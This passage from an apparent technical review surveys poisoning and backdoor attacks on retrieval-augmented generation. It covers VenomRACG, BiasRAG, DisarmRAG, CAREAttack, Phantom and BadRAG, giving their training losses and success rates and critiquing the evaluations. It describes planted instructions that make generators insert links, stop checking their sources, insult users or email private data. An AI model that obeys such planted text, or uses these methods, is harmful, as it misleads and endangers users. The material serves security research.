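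How a false passage is written also affects whether models accept it. Older studies reached very different results on how often models keep their own answer when a passage contradicts it, and Jeripity Venkata attributes much of the difference to how the researchers made their false passages. In one study, researchers swapped a name in a real passage but left details that fitted the original person, and models ignored the passage about 47% of the time. In another, researchers used fluent passages written to support the false answer, and models accepted about 96% of them. GPT-4 wrote TrojanRAG's passages for each false answer, so they are of the second type.

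Passages have more influence when they agree. In a 2022 study that Jeripity Venkata reviews, models given 50–100 passages fell back on a memorised answer less than 3.6% of the time. If the passages disagree, models tend to follow the one that matches their memorised answer. When Clop and Teglia placed a passage containing an instruction at each of ten positions among nine ordinary passages, generators followed the instruction less often the further down it appeared.

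These figures come from controlled tests, and earlier research suggests that results from artificial conflicts don't reliably carry over to real RAG systems. Jeripity Venkata's questions were mostly about films, books and other creative works. The figures also concern plain statements of fact, whereas an attacker may want the system to produce flawed code or a slanted description, or to take an action.

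### Vulnerable code

VenomRACG is the attack that Li, Lin and colleagues built for *Exploring the Security Threats of Retriever Backdoors in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation*. It targets assistants that look up existing code before writing new code. The attacker publishes a retriever that associates a common word in a request, such as "file", with a rare variable name in the code. (The paper calls the word the target and the variable name the trigger. In the terms used here, the word is the trigger.)

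To train the retriever, the attacker takes ordinary pairs of descriptions and Python functions. Wherever a description contains the trigger word, the attacker renames one variable in the function, choosing the one whose renaming changes the function's vector the most. The function's meaning then explains the match less well, so the retriever has to rely on the new name. With "file" as the trigger word, this put a planted snippet in the top ten results for 64% of queries, compared with 28% when the attacker renamed the variable closest in meaning to the new name.

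The attacker then adds ten pieces of code with known security flaws, each containing the rare name, to a corpus of about 22,000. These snippets contain no claims or instructions, and the attacker doesn't tailor them to particular requests. The attack succeeds only if the generator imitates their flaws while writing something else. About 1,390 test queries contained "file", so most of them can't have been requests for anything close to one of the ten snippets.

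Li and colleagues count retrieval as successful when at least one planted snippet reaches the top k. They judge the output by asking a language model, DeepSeek-R1, whether the generated code contains a vulnerability. The generator received ten snippets, so the vulnerability rate should be compared with the top-ten retrieval rate. The paper's abstract pairs a vulnerability rate of over 40% with the top-five retrieval rate of 51% instead of the top-ten rate of 66%, which makes the loss between retrieval and generation look smaller than it was.

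| Trigger word | Attacker has seen the corpus | Planted snippet in top ten | Vulnerable code, GPT-4o | Vulnerable code, DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| given | Yes | 51.2% | 36.0% | 36.3% |
| file | Yes | 63.7% | 39.3% | 42.2% |
| get | Yes | 51.2% | 33.9% | 32.4% |
| given | No | 66.1% | 41.4% | 38.7% |
| file | No | 55.8% | 29.5% | 24.4% |
| get | No | 53.5% | 29.5% | 32.9% |

Without an attack, the vulnerability rates were 17.6% for GPT-4o and 7.6% for DeepSeek-R1. VenomRACG roughly doubles GPT-4o's rate and multiplies DeepSeek's by three to six, but the baseline is doubtful. BadCode, an older attack that the paper uses for comparison, got a planted snippet into the top ten for at most 4% of queries, yet DeepSeek's code was still vulnerable 18–23% of the time. Retrieving so few planted snippets can't explain the rise from 7.6%. The paper doesn't say which queries the no-attack figure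 covers, and requests containing the trigger words may lead to riskier code on their own.

BadCode's results therefore better show what happens when the planted code mostly stays out of the prompt. VenomRACG raises the share of vulnerable code by about 4 to 21 percentage points over BadCode. That means only about 7–35% of the extra retrievals changed the outcome, and in the rest the generator wrote the code it would have written anyway. The weakest case was "file" with DeepSeek and an unseen corpus, where retrieving the planted code 56% of the time added less than four points.

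The scoring is also uncertain. Two people reviewed 100 of the generated programs, and the judge flagged 71% of those they considered vulnerable and cleared 77% of those they considered safe. These percentages fit only a split of 52 vulnerable and 48 safe programs, so the judge must have flagged 48 in total. The main results give a rate of 29.5% for the same trigger, generator and setting. If the 100 programs were a random sample, chance alone would be very unlikely to explain a gap that large.

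### Slanted descriptions

A slanted answer can be harder to recognise than a false one, because each sentence in it may be defensible. TrojanRAG's bias test avoided this problem by having the generator return a fixed label. *Phantom* (2024) aimed to elicit biased opinions by poisoning only the corpus. BiasRAG, Bagwe and colleagues' attack, trains the retriever to produce slanted text about a chosen social group. The main target groups were Jews, women, elderly people and African Americans.

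The backdoor needs two things in the same query, a short meaningless token and a mention of the group. For a triggered question $q^*$ about the group, training pulls the question towards a word $b$ from a list associated with the intended bias:

$$L_{\text{target}}=-\log\frac{e^{s(q^*,b)}}{e^{s(q^*,b)}+e^{s(q^*,p^+)}+\sum_{j} e^{s(q^*,p_j^-)}}$$

Here $s$ is the similarity score and the $p_j^-$ are irrelevant passages. The passage that answers the question, $p^+$, is also in the denominator, so training lowers its similarity to the question too. Two more losses preserve ordinary retrieval, one for questions about other groups that contain the trigger token and one for questions about the target group that don't. Training changes only the query encoder, so the passage vectors stay the same.

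The planted passages have to suit questions about the group in general and lead the generator to use words from the list. It isn't clear how the attacker gets the generator to use those words. The paper's formula for choosing a passage scores the bias in the generator's answer, but the text describes a search for wording that is fluent and close to the expected queries. If the text is right, the generator played no part in choosing the passages.

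The attack's success score is the percentage of answers containing a listed word, minus the same percentage for an ordinary RAG system. On open-ended text generation with GPT-3.5, the score was 90% for triggered prompts about the target group and 7% for triggered prompts about other groups. Without the trigger token, the score for the target group was still 22%, so the slant isn't well hidden. On multiple-choice questions about stereotypes, the attack scored 75%. Scores also varied by generator, from 64% on GPT-2 to 85% on LLaMA-2.

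However, a stereotype word in an answer is weak evidence of prejudice. The words on the published list are mostly everyday adjectives for people's character, many of them complimentary. The score also doesn't account for context, so an answer that criticises a stereotype can count as a success if it repeats the word. Bagwe and colleagues acknowledge that human ratings would give a fuller picture.

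The scores also can't be used to work out how much of the attack's effect was lost between retrieval and output. For religion, the retriever returned a planted passage in the top five for 73.5% of triggered queries, but the output scores for the three kinds of bias were 83–84%, 85% and 89%. Unless the two measurements used different queries, some biased answers must have been produced without a planted passage. The bias may have come from the rest of the corpus, because an encoder that favours certain words can also retrieve ordinary passages that contain them. Consistent with this, the backdoored encoder scored 61% without any planted passages. The planted passages scored 59% with an ordinary encoder.

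The paper's headline result is 90%, but its tables on defences and further fine-tuning put the complete attack at about 59–60%, even with no defence in place. The paper doesn't explain the difference. The comparison with TrojanRAG, which scored 25%, is also hard to trust because the appendix wrongly describes TrojanRAG as a backdoored generator.

A slant could also grow over time. Tran and colleagues describe a corpus attack that turns a system's biased answers into new documents and feeds them back into the corpus.

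### Followed instructions

Users trigger the backdoor in Clop and Teglia's attack by asking about a chosen topic, with no special token. The victim fine-tunes a retriever on a dataset from the attacker that labels the same document as correct for every question about that topic. The document contains an instruction to the generator. One version makes answers about Alzheimer's disease invite the user to click a link, and another makes answers about nutrition advertise a meal delivery service with a discount code.

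Because the retriever is trained to return the planted document, the document only has to make the generator follow its instructions. Clop and Teglia compared this attack with corpus poisoning, which uses an ordinary retriever. In corpus poisoning, the planted documents also needed passages about the topic, written by ChatGPT, to have any chance of ranking highly. Their tests used a medical collection of 3,633 documents and a general one of over five million.

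The backdoored retriever ranked the document first for 97–100% of queries on the topic. Corpus poisoning reached first place for 63% of Alzheimer's queries in the small collection and 17% in the large one. For nutrition queries, the figures were 14% and 6%. The backdoor barely changed ordinary retrieval, so a developer who checked only the retriever's accuracy would have seen the improvement they expected from fine-tuning.

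An answer counted as a success if it contained the link or the code. String matching works better here than for false claims because a clean system would not normally produce either one. With the backdoor, Llama-3-8B produced the link or code for 95–100% of queries and Mistral-7B for 91–100%, so few attacks failed after retrieval. With corpus poisoning and five or ten documents in the prompt, Llama-3's success rate equaled the retrieval rate in every test, so for that generator the backdoor's advantage came almost entirely from retrieval.

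By contrast, Vicuna-7B followed the instruction less often as more documents were added to the prompt. For Alzheimer's queries in the medical collection, the link appeared in 75% of answers with three documents, 35% with five and 17% with ten. The extra documents weakened the instruction's effect even though the backdoor always ranked the document containing it first. Vicuna followed the nutrition instruction more often, in 71–92% of answers. Clop and Teglia suspect that generators follow an instruction more readily when it fits the subject, but the two tests differ in both topic and task.

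In the more recent *SearchInject* (2026), all 104 selected documents with injected instructions reached the top five, but the study confirmed no case in which Qwen3-4B or Phi-4-mini carried one out. Four cases remained unresolved for each combination of model and prompt. Some instructions were demanding, and five answers that first looked like successes lacked the required cipher. These small models may have failed partly because the tasks were too hard, so the result doesn't show that they would ignore a simpler instruction, such as a request to add a link.

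### One document for a whole topic

A false claim is fairly easy to retrieve by relevance because it answers the question, whereas an instruction about how to answer resembles nothing that users ask. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) tested malicious text on 11 standard retrieval collections and found that natural queries never retrieved it unless an attacker had optimised it for retrieval.

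Adding text about the topic helps, but a single document has trouble staying close to many different questions. Suppose every pair of questions on a topic has cosine similarity $c$. The vector closest to all of them points towards their average, and with many questions its similarity to each is about $\sqrt{c}$. One document could therefore reach a similarity of at most 0.8 to every question on a narrow topic with $c=0.64$, and 0.6 on a broad topic with $c=0.36$. If an honest passage written about one particular question scores 0.7, the attacker's document ranks above it only on the narrow topic. This fits the gap between Alzheimer's disease and nutrition under corpus poisoning. A larger collection makes the attack harder because it holds more passages that match individual questions closely.

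Backdoor training gets around the limit by changing the questions' vectors. Clop and Teglia keep the document's vector fixed and train the query encoder until it places questions on the topic near that vector, however different their vectors were before.

Once the generator has the instruction, it can put the same link or advertisement into any answer, so one document is enough for the whole topic. A false answer has to fit its question, which is why TrojanRAG planted five passages for each question. Vulnerable code and slanted descriptions fall between these two cases, since the same flaw or stereotype can appear in many answers but not in all.

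| Attack | What the retriever learns | What the passage supplies | What counts as success | Retrieval | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VenomRACG | Common word to rare variable name | Flawed code to imitate | A judge model finds a vulnerability | 51–66% (top ten) | 24–42%, against 18–26% for BadCode |
| BiasRAG | Token plus group to bias words | Slanted text about the group | A listed word appears | 73.5% (top five, religion) | 83–89% (religion) |
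| Clop and Teglia | Topic to one document | An instruction | The link or code appears | 97–100% (first place) | 91–100% for Llama-3 and Mistral, 17–92% for Vicuna |

The output rates can't be used to rank the three kinds of harm, because the studies used different generators and very different tests of success. The contrast between code and instructions still makes sense. A programming model can write a working function without using the planted snippet, and may leave out the flaw even if it borrows the rest. Following an instruction to add a link takes one small, definite action that doesn't interfere with answering the question. A retriever that reliably returns the document may be nearly enough for this attack, provided the generator follows planted instructions as readily as Llama-3. An attacker who wants insecure code has more to gain from improving the passage.

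## When the generator checks its sources

Most poisoning experiments use a prompt that tells the generator to answer from the retrieved passages. Developers often also ask it to check those passages, and a generator that compares them with its own knowledge may reject a false claim even when every passage repeats it. Dai, Ji and colleagues (2026) call this self-correction in *DisarmRAG*. They found that ordinary requests to check the passages cut the average success of earlier poisoning attacks from 82.3% to 22.3%. Their attack, also called DisarmRAG, edits the retriever so that it delivers the false passages together with an instruction to stop checking.

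### How much a checking prompt helps

The first study ran five earlier attacks, which only add passages to the corpus, on questions from Natural Questions, with Contriever as the retriever. Dai and colleagues collected common prompt requests from research papers and public prompt libraries and reduced them to three: keep the answer short, check the passages for false information, and use real-world knowledge. They tested all eight combinations on five models.

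The version of PoisonedRAG that needs no access to the retriever succeeded 91% of the time on GPT-4o mini, 89% on Qwen-Max and 81% on DeepSeek-R1 when the prompt asked only for a short answer. The rates were 44%, 27% and 24% when the prompt asked for both kinds of checking and didn't ask for a short answer.

The table shows the study's full results for the three strongest attacks, averaged over all five models. The attacks are GASLITE, which adds optimised text to a passage to raise its rank, and two versions of PoisonedRAG.

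| Checking requested | No request for a short answer | Short answer requested |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 82% |
| Check the passages | 37% | 52% |
| Use real-world knowledge | 38% | 56% |
| Both | 26% | 35% |

The 82.3% starting point therefore comes from a prompt that asks for short answers. With no extra request at all, the same attacks succeeded 61% of the time, so part of the reported drop comes from removing the request for brevity. In each column, the two checking requests together prevent a little over half of the successes. (The published 22.3% is slightly below the 26% in the table. Averaging all five attacks gives a fall from 74% to 23%, which doesn't quite match either.)

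Short answers may help the attacker because they leave the model no room to work through a contradiction. They may also affect the scoring. In their main tests, Dai and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the answer contains the attacker's string and omits the correct one, and a longer answer is more likely to mention both. This rule excludes answers that mention the false claim only to reject it, but it also wrongly excludes answers that endorse the false claim and dismiss the correct one as a common mistake.

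The study measures how much checking helps, but not whether it also makes the generator reject true passages that would update its knowledge. Defences can also help the attacker. Dahal and Xiong found that some defences led the system to give the attacker's answer to questions where the undefended system hadn't.

*Confundo* (2026) supports the broader point that earlier experiments overstated what poisoning could do, because they left out parts of a realistic pipeline.

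### Checking in newer models

Zhurekbay, Liu and Li (2026), in *DenialRAG*, tested more recent generators against five attacks that each plant a single passage. They compared an undefended system with two ways of encouraging checks. One adds sceptical instructions to the prompt, and the other, AstuteRAG, has the generator reconcile the passages with its own knowledge before it answers. These are the average success rates of the five attacks on 100 questions from Natural Questions:

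| Generator | No defence | Sceptical instructions | AstuteRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 74% | 70% | 54% |
| GPT-4o mini | 74% | 36% | 23% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72% | 16% | 7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 50% | 16% | 49% |

Without a defence, GPT-5.2 was about as easy to mislead as GPT-4o mini, but it improved much more when asked to check its sources. DeepSeek-V4-flash responded well to sceptical instructions but hardly at all to AstuteRAG, so how well a model corrects false passages depends heavily on how the system asks it to do so. The scoring counts any mention of the attacker's answer as a successful attack, even when the model rejects that answer, so the real benefit of checking could be larger than measured.

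A model's memory is less useful against a claim that something has changed. Without a defence, GPT-5.5 gave the attacker's answer 46% of the time when the planted passage simply stated that answer, and 76% when the passage presented the correct answer as out of date. Zhurekbay and colleagues suggest that a model can recognise when a passage contradicts what it learned but can't easily tell whether the passage is newer.

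### Why relevance won't deliver the instruction

DisarmRAG uses several false passages to supply the attacker's answer and another passage, the suppressing instruction, to tell the generator not to check them. Both kinds have to be among the top five retrieved passages. The false passages usually rank that high on relevance alone, but an instruction about how to treat evidence doesn't match any particular question.

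An attacker could put the instruction and the false claim in the same passage, but the extra text would weaken the match with the question and make the passage read oddly. The attacker could also alter the instruction's wording to move its vector closer to the question's. Dai and colleagues tried three existing methods for this. HotFlip, which swaps individual tokens, got the instruction into the top five for 34% of questions, and a method designed to keep the text readable did so for 15%.

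GASLITE succeeded for every question, but its text was nearly gibberish. Its perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text, was 2,818, compared with 35 for normal text. A simple filter could remove such a passage, but without one, GASLITE's version of the instruction led GPT-4o mini to give the attacker's answer 83% of the time, compared with 94% for the finished attack. Much of DisarmRAG's advantage over ordinary poisoning therefore comes from the instruction itself, and editing the retriever lets the attacker deliver that instruction in ordinary prose.

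### Changing one link in the retriever

Model editing changes a specific behaviour of a trained model without fully retraining it. It has harmless uses, such as updating a retriever to handle new documents (*Model Editing for New Document Integration in Generative Information Retrieval*, 2026). The scope of an edit is hard to control. Li, Xu and Xu (2026) explain in *ALOE* that an edit can apply too narrowly and memorise one prompt, or too broadly and disrupt related knowledge.

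A layer of the retriever multiplies its input $h$ by a matrix of weights $W$. DisarmRAG adds a low-rank change to that matrix, $\Delta W = UV^{\top}$, where $U$ and $V$ have very few columns. With one column each, the change in the layer's output is

$$\Delta W h = u\,(v^{\top}h)$$

The vector $u$ sets the direction of the change, and $v^{\top}h$ sets its size for each input. If $v^{\top}h$ is 1 for one text and 0.02 for another, the second text shifts only 2% as far as the first. Specifying such an edit to a 768-by-768 weight matrix takes 1,536 numbers instead of 589,824. But a low-rank edit isn't necessarily local, because $v^{\top}h$ can be large for many inputs.

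A second network, the editor, produces $U$ and $V$. Dai and colleagues trained it on 100 examples from public datasets to turn the gradient for a given query and instruction into a weight change. Its objective, in simplified notation, is

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{link}}+\lambda\Big[\big(1-E(q)^{\top}E'(q)\big)+\big(1-E(n)^{\top}E'(n)\big)\Big]$$

where $q$ is the target query, $n$ is another query, and $E$ and $E'$ are the retriever before and after the edit. The first term is a contrastive loss that brings the target query and the instruction together. It also pushes the query away from a harmless instruction and the suppressing instruction away from $n$. For vectors of length 1, the bracket is zero when neither query has moved, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily any movement counts against the edit.

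Dai and colleagues' attack moves the vector of the attacker's instruction and leaves users' query vectors in place, whereas Clop and Teglia's attack moves the queries. Dai and colleagues reason that ordinary retrieval needs stable query vectors but doesn't need the instruction to stay in its original place. Their attack therefore depends on the victim indexing the corpus with the edited retriever, as anyone who downloaded it for a new system would do.

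Penalizing changes to the query embeddings mattered more than keeping the edit low-rank. The unedited retriever found 77% of the correct passages for Natural Questions in its top 100 results, and the edited one found 76%. When Dai and colleagues kept the low-rank edit but removed the penalty, the figure fell to about 10%.

Training the retriever directly to make the query and instruction more similar reduced it to about 4%. Other retraining may be less destructive. TrojanRAG trains on clean questions alongside the triggered ones to preserve ordinary retrieval, and Dai and colleagues describe no such safeguard in this test. Editing is clearly faster. Training the editor took under six minutes for a single target, and applying an edit took about two and a half seconds.

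It is less certain how well the edit leaves queries close to the target unaffected. Dai and colleagues describe $n$ as similar in meaning to the target query, but in their published example the target is about a television series and $n$ is about photosynthesis. If the other examples are like this, the editor mostly learned to leave unrelated queries alone. A question about another season of the same series might still retrieve the instruction, and average retrieval scores across a dataset would hardly show it. Rewordings of the target query retrieved the instruction more than 99% of the time.

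### Results on six models

The attack works only if the victim adopts the edited retriever and the attacker gets passages into the corpus. Dai and colleagues argue that the first condition is realistic because developers often download modified retrievers from strangers. They counted 355 fine-tuned variants of one popular retriever, BGE-M3, on the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

The main tests used 100 questions from each of three datasets. For each question, Contriever retrieved five passages, and the generator's prompt included an instruction to check them. The table gives DisarmRAG's success rate, with the rate for the best of three attacks that only poison the corpus in brackets.

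| Generator | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 94% (48%) | 84% (59%) | 87% (43%) |
| Qwen-Max | 80% (32%) | 89% (56%) | 73% (38%) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 82% (26%) | 81% (48%) | 76% (30%) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95% (31%) | 89% (50%) | 82% (35%) |
| QwQ | 93% (31%) | 85% (44%) | 82% (35%) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 91% (22%) | 82% (30%) | 69% (23%) |

Only four of these 18 results reach the success rates above 90% claimed in the abstract, all on Natural Questions. The gain over corpus poisoning is still large in every case, from 25 to 68 points.

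On Natural Questions, the instruction always reached the top five, and false passages took nearly all the remaining places. The generator rarely received legitimate evidence, so it could check the false claim only against its memory. The corpus-only attacks also filled almost every place with false passages. DisarmRAG in effect replaced one of them with the instruction, and success on GPT-4o mini rose from 48% to 94%.

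Retrieving legitimate passages alongside the false ones weakens the attack. When the system retrieved twice as many passages as the attacker had planted, the attack's success rate fell to a little over 70% on GPT-4o mini and about 60% on Qwen-Max.

DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ are trained to reason at length before answering, but this didn't protect them from DisarmRAG. On Natural Questions, corpus poisoning misled them less than a third of the time, yet DisarmRAG succeeded more often on them than on most of the other models. Their reasoning may have helped them reject false passages only while they were still checking them for errors.

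Dai and colleagues selected the instruction for its performance against a set of defensive prompts, and their main tests used a prompt from that set, which could have inflated the attack's success rate. They therefore also tested four of the models with prompts from outside the set, and the attack still succeeded 85–94% of the time. One of these prompts was an instruction to ignore any instructions in the retrieved text, and when it was used alone, the attack succeeded 90–94% of the time. Changing the retriever had a larger effect, with success ranging from 65% to 84% for two others, SimCSE and GTE.

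### More than one target

For the main results, Dai and colleagues edited a fresh copy of the retriever for each question. A victim downloads only one copy, so an attacker who wants to control several answers has to make all the edits in that copy. On Natural Questions, success fell from 90% with five targets in one retriever to 84% with ten and 78% with 25. The fall was smaller on the other datasets, from 83% to 78% on HotpotQA and from 86% to 83% on MS-MARCO.

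The retriever still returned the instruction for 96% of the 25 Natural Questions targets, down from 100% with five, so a missing instruction can explain only a small part of the 12-point loss. The multiple edits may have pushed some false passages out of the top five, but the paper doesn't report how many remained.

Ordinary retrieval also gets slightly worse as the attacker adds targets. The share of correct passages in the top 100 for Natural Questions fell by 1.1 percentage points with one target and by 3.6 with 25. On HotpotQA, a score for how high the first correct passage ranks fell from 64.0 to 58.9 with 25 targets.

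The triggers in these tests are specific questions, as in ordinary corpus poisoning. Anyone who asks one, or a close rewording of it, may get the false answer. An auditor would have to guess which question to ask, and the edit is useful to the attacker only if somebody eventually asks it.

All six generators date from 2024 or 2025, so the results don't show whether newer models would follow the instruction. Tests on GPT-5.2 by Zhurekbay and colleagues give mixed evidence. When a planted passage directly told GPT-5.2 to give the attacker's answer, it complied on 92% of Natural Questions queries without a defence, but on only 16% with InstructRAG, a defence that uses sceptical instructions. DisarmRAG succeeded against InstructRAG 76–81% of the time, but Dai and colleagues didn't test it on GPT-5.2.

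### Editing for a hundred questions at once

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe CAREAttack in *Conflict-Aware Retriever Editing for Knowledge Injection Attacks on LLM-Based RAG Systems*. The attack also edits a released retriever, but it uses no suppressing instruction. It makes the retriever rank false passages above true ones for 100 chosen questions at a time. The tests, published in June 2026, used two more recent retrievers, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B and BGE-M3.

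For each target question $i$, the attacker records the activation $k_i$ that the question produces inside a layer. The attacker then works out the change $r_i$ in the layer's output that would bring the question closer to its false passages and further from the true ones. One weight change has to serve all the questions:

$$\min_{\Delta W}\;\sum_i \lVert \Delta W k_i-r_i\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert\Delta W\rVert^2$$

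The last term discourages large changes. A formula gives the solution directly, so this step needs no trained editor. On the Qwen retriever, the attack edits parts of three late layers, which make up 1.6% of the model's weights. Unlike DisarmRAG, the attack moves the questions' embeddings.

Two target questions conflict when they produce similar activations but need incompatible changes. In the extreme case, both produce the same activation $k$, but one needs the change $r$ and the other needs $-r$. The total error is then smallest when $\Delta W k=0$, so the edit has no effect on either question.

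Liu and colleagues look for such pairs and put them in separate groups. They calculate an edit for each group, remove the parts of the edits that oppose each other, and add up the rest. DisarmRAG uses a similar correction when it trains its editor for several targets. This can help when the activations are similar but not when they are identical, because a single matrix can't turn the same input into two different outputs.

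Conflicts had little effect on retrieval. On Natural Questions with the Qwen retriever, a single edit that ignored conflicts put an average of 4.90 of each question's five false passages in the top five. Handling conflicts raised the average to 5.00, and random groups of the same sizes raised it to 4.93. Across both retrievers and all three datasets, the gain from handling conflicts was at most 0.10 of a passage. The questions came from general collections, and an attacker who targeted many closely related questions might face more conflicts.

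The edit also changes the rankings for other questions, so a second stage adjusts the same weights to restore them. On Natural Questions with the Qwen retriever, the first stage changed the average number of correct passages in the top five by 0.075 for questions outside the target list. The second stage reduced that change to 0.002 and lowered the attack's average from 5.00 to 4.93. The clean system found only 0.28 correct passages per target question, so a change of 0.075 isn't trivial. Comparing averages could also hide damage, since improvements on some questions offset losses on others.

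Liu and colleagues also tested planting the false passages without modifying the retriever, which TrojanRAG's evaluation did not do. These are the results with the Qwen retriever, with and without the full edit.

| Dataset | False passages in top five: planted only | With edited retriever | Attacker's answer, LLaMA-7B: planted only | With edited retriever | Attacker's answer, Mistral-7B: planted only | With edited retriever |
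|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 2.65 | 4.93 | 62% | 86% | 73% | 98% |
| MS-MARCO | 1.87 | 4.84 | 29% | 78% | 47% | 93% |
| HotpotQA | 4.72 | 5.00 | 76% | 81% | 94% | 96% |

The edit helps greatly on MS-MARCO and hardly at all on HotpotQA, where an ordinary retriever already returned nearly all the false passages. An attacker could also get much of the same benefit by writing better passages. PoisonedRAG's passages, which are tailored to each question, took an average of 4.57 of the top five places on Natural Questions and 4.09 on MS-MARCO with an unedited retriever. The answer test didn't include them, so its results probably overstate how much editing adds to a well-written corpus attack.

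After Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the edited Qwen retriever on harmless data, it kept 82–94% of the attack's gain in retrieved passages. It is unknown how well the attack would work against a generator that checks its sources. The answer test used two small, older models and asked them for a concise answer, the kind of request that made poisoning easier in Dai and colleagues' study.

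## Coordinated attacks that leave the retriever unchanged

DisarmRAG and CAREAttack require the victim to adopt a retriever that the attacker has edited. An attacker can also coordinate an attack on retrieval and generation without changing the retriever, either by writing a single passage that ranks highly and controls the generator or by altering the generator's prompt or weights.

### One passage with a part for each model

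*Phantom* describes an attack that plants one document, which takes effect whenever a query contains a chosen name, such as a company's or a celebrity's, whatever the rest of the query is about. The attack is designed for systems that answer questions from the files on someone's computer, where an attacker could plant a document through a spam email or a malicious download. The attacker has copies of the retriever and the generator and can compute gradients through both.

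The planted passage has three parts: a string aimed at the retriever, a string aimed at the generator, and a command. The attacker writes the retriever's string first. Starting from $n$ ordinary queries $q_i$, the attacker adds the trigger $t$ to a copy of each one, then searches for a passage $p$ that minimises

$$L_{\text{ret}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[s(p,q_i)-s(p,q_i\oplus t)\big]$$

where $s$ is the similarity score and $\oplus$ means "with the trigger added". The loss falls as the passage moves towards the triggered queries and away from the ordinary ones. Cheng and colleagues get a similar result with TrojanRAG by training the encoder, whereas here the encoder stays fixed and the passage moves. Merely repeating the trigger many times didn't work, and the passage never reached the top-k. Genuine passages about the same subject probably matched the queries better.

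The attacker then writes the generator's string. Its purpose is to make a particular opening $o$ as likely as possible, because a model that has begun an answer in the attacker's words will usually continue in the same vein. For triggered queries $q_j$ with retrieved passages $C_j$, the loss is

$$L_{\text{gen}}=-\sum_j \log P(o\mid q_j,C_j)$$

The attacker optimises for retrieval before the generator's string exists, so the first step uses only the retriever's string and the command. Inserting the generator's string later changes the passage's vector, which can lower its rank, and the second loss doesn't correct for this.

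The researchers tested attacks with five goals: refusing to answer, giving a biased opinion, insulting or threatening the user, revealing the retrieved passages, and emailing them out. The table shows how often the attack produced a hostile opinion of the named company, person or product. Without the attack, the rate was always zero.

| Trigger | Passage missed the top five | Gemma-2B | Vicuna-7B | Gemma-7B | Llama-3-8B |
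|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 9.3% | 80.0% | 89.3% | 82.7% | 88.0% |
| LeBron James | 4.0% | 90.7% | 81.3% | 82.7% | 96.0% |
| Xbox | 10.7% | 88.0% | 88.0% | 84.0% | 85.3% |

When the passage was retrieved, the attack succeeded against the generators in about 85–100% of cases (each success rate divided by the retrieval rate). With the LeBron James trigger, it succeeded every time against Llama-3, so it failed only when the passage wasn't retrieved.

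The generator's string wasn't always necessary. Gemma-2B and Llama-3 gave the hostile opinion from the command alone. For Vicuna and Gemma-7B, adding the string improved success by a reported 38–39%. The string mattered most for insults and threats, which safety training discourages. The command alone never produced them, but with a longer optimised string, Vicuna insulted the user in 52% of tests and Llama-3 made a threat in 28%. For the email task, the string raised Llama-3's success only from 55% to 64%.

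The refusal results are less impressive than they look, because Gemma-7B declined to answer 57% of the Spotify questions without the attack and 67% with it.

These rates come from only 25 queries per trigger, with three runs each. If an attack succeeds on 20 of 25 queries, a 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 61% to 91%. Repeating the test with new random seeds does little to narrow this interval, because the queries are the same. Most of the differences between generators in the table are therefore too small to interpret.

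The researchers also attacked Chat with RTX, an NVIDIA application that runs a RAG system on a user's computer. They didn't know which retriever it used, so they optimised the passage on Contriever. In their published examples, the application ranked the planted passage first and carried out its command, once to disparage a product and once to reveal private emails. These examples show that the attack can work on a retriever the attacker doesn't know, but not how often it succeeds.

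### A whole topic as the trigger

*BadRAG* (Xue, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) uses a group of related words as a trigger, because users can refer to the same subject in many ways and a trigger built on one name would miss the others. For a political topic, the attacker collects frequent terms from news sites or Wikipedia, and a query containing any of them should retrieve a planted passage. The attacker has a copy of the retriever but knows nothing about the generator.

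For one trigger word, the passage minimises a contrastive loss:

$$L=-\log\frac{e^{s(q\oplus t,\,p)}}{e^{s(q\oplus t,\,p)}+\sum_i e^{s(q_i,\,p)}}$$

The attack uses the contrastive loss that trains retrievers, but it keeps the encoder fixed and optimizes the passage's tokens. The loss treats the triggered query as the correct match for the passage and queries without the trigger as incorrect matches.

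A single passage can't easily stay close to queries containing very different words. Xue and colleagues therefore write one passage for each word, group the passages whose vectors are similar, and optimise one merged passage for each group. Ten merged passages gave a retrieval rate of 98.2%. Without the grouping step, the rate was 29.6% with ten passages and 71.5% with 200.

How often a planted passage ranked first depended heavily on the retriever. With Contriever, it did so for an average of 98.9% of queries with the trigger and 0.15% of queries without it. For triggered queries, the rate was 14% to 23% with DPR, the retriever from Karpukhin and colleagues' paper, and 16% to 64% with ANCE. DPR's rate was lowest on Natural Questions and ANCE's was lowest on MS-MARCO. In each case, the retriever had been trained on that dataset. Contriever had no such training in these tests. Results on Contriever,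 which is also the main retriever in *Phantom*, may therefore overstate the danger to a retriever trained for the questions it receives.

Xue and colleagues influence the generator through what the passage says, without optimising its wording. To slant answers, they plant real articles that cover only one side of a subject. The share of negative answers from GPT-4 rose from 0.2% to 72% for questions about Donald Trump, from 3% to 79% for TikTok, and from zero to 30% for questions containing the word "Chinese". Claude 3 Opus was somewhat more resistant, at 53%, 76% and 17%. When the planted passages were invented attacks on Trump instead of real articles, GPT-4 gave negative answers only 4% of the time. Like the passages in BALD-RAG, the real articles would pass a check for false claims.

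Xue and colleagues also made models refuse to answer by planting text that describes the retrieved material as private. GPT-4 refused 72–75% of triggered questions and Claude 3 more than 98%. GPT-4 refused only 2% of the time when simply instructed to disregard the retrieved text. The researchers attribute Claude's higher rate to stronger safety training, which helps the attacker in this case.

These high output rates almost certainly come from tests with Contriever. Claude refused 99.5% of triggered Natural Questions queries, but DPR put a planted passage in its top ten for only 17% of those queries, and ANCE did so for 75%. Most of the passages that caused the refusals would never have reached the generator with DPR, and many would not have with ANCE.

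### Why two models' gradients don't add up

Changes that make a passage more persuasive can make it harder to retrieve, and vice versa. Wang and colleagues try to avoid this trade-off with Joint-GCG, an attack that optimises for both the retriever and the generator at every step. It adds 32 tokens (short pieces of text that a model reads as units) to a passage that already supports the false answer to one question. Joint-GCG extends GCG, a search method that repeatedly replaces tokens to make a chosen output more likely.

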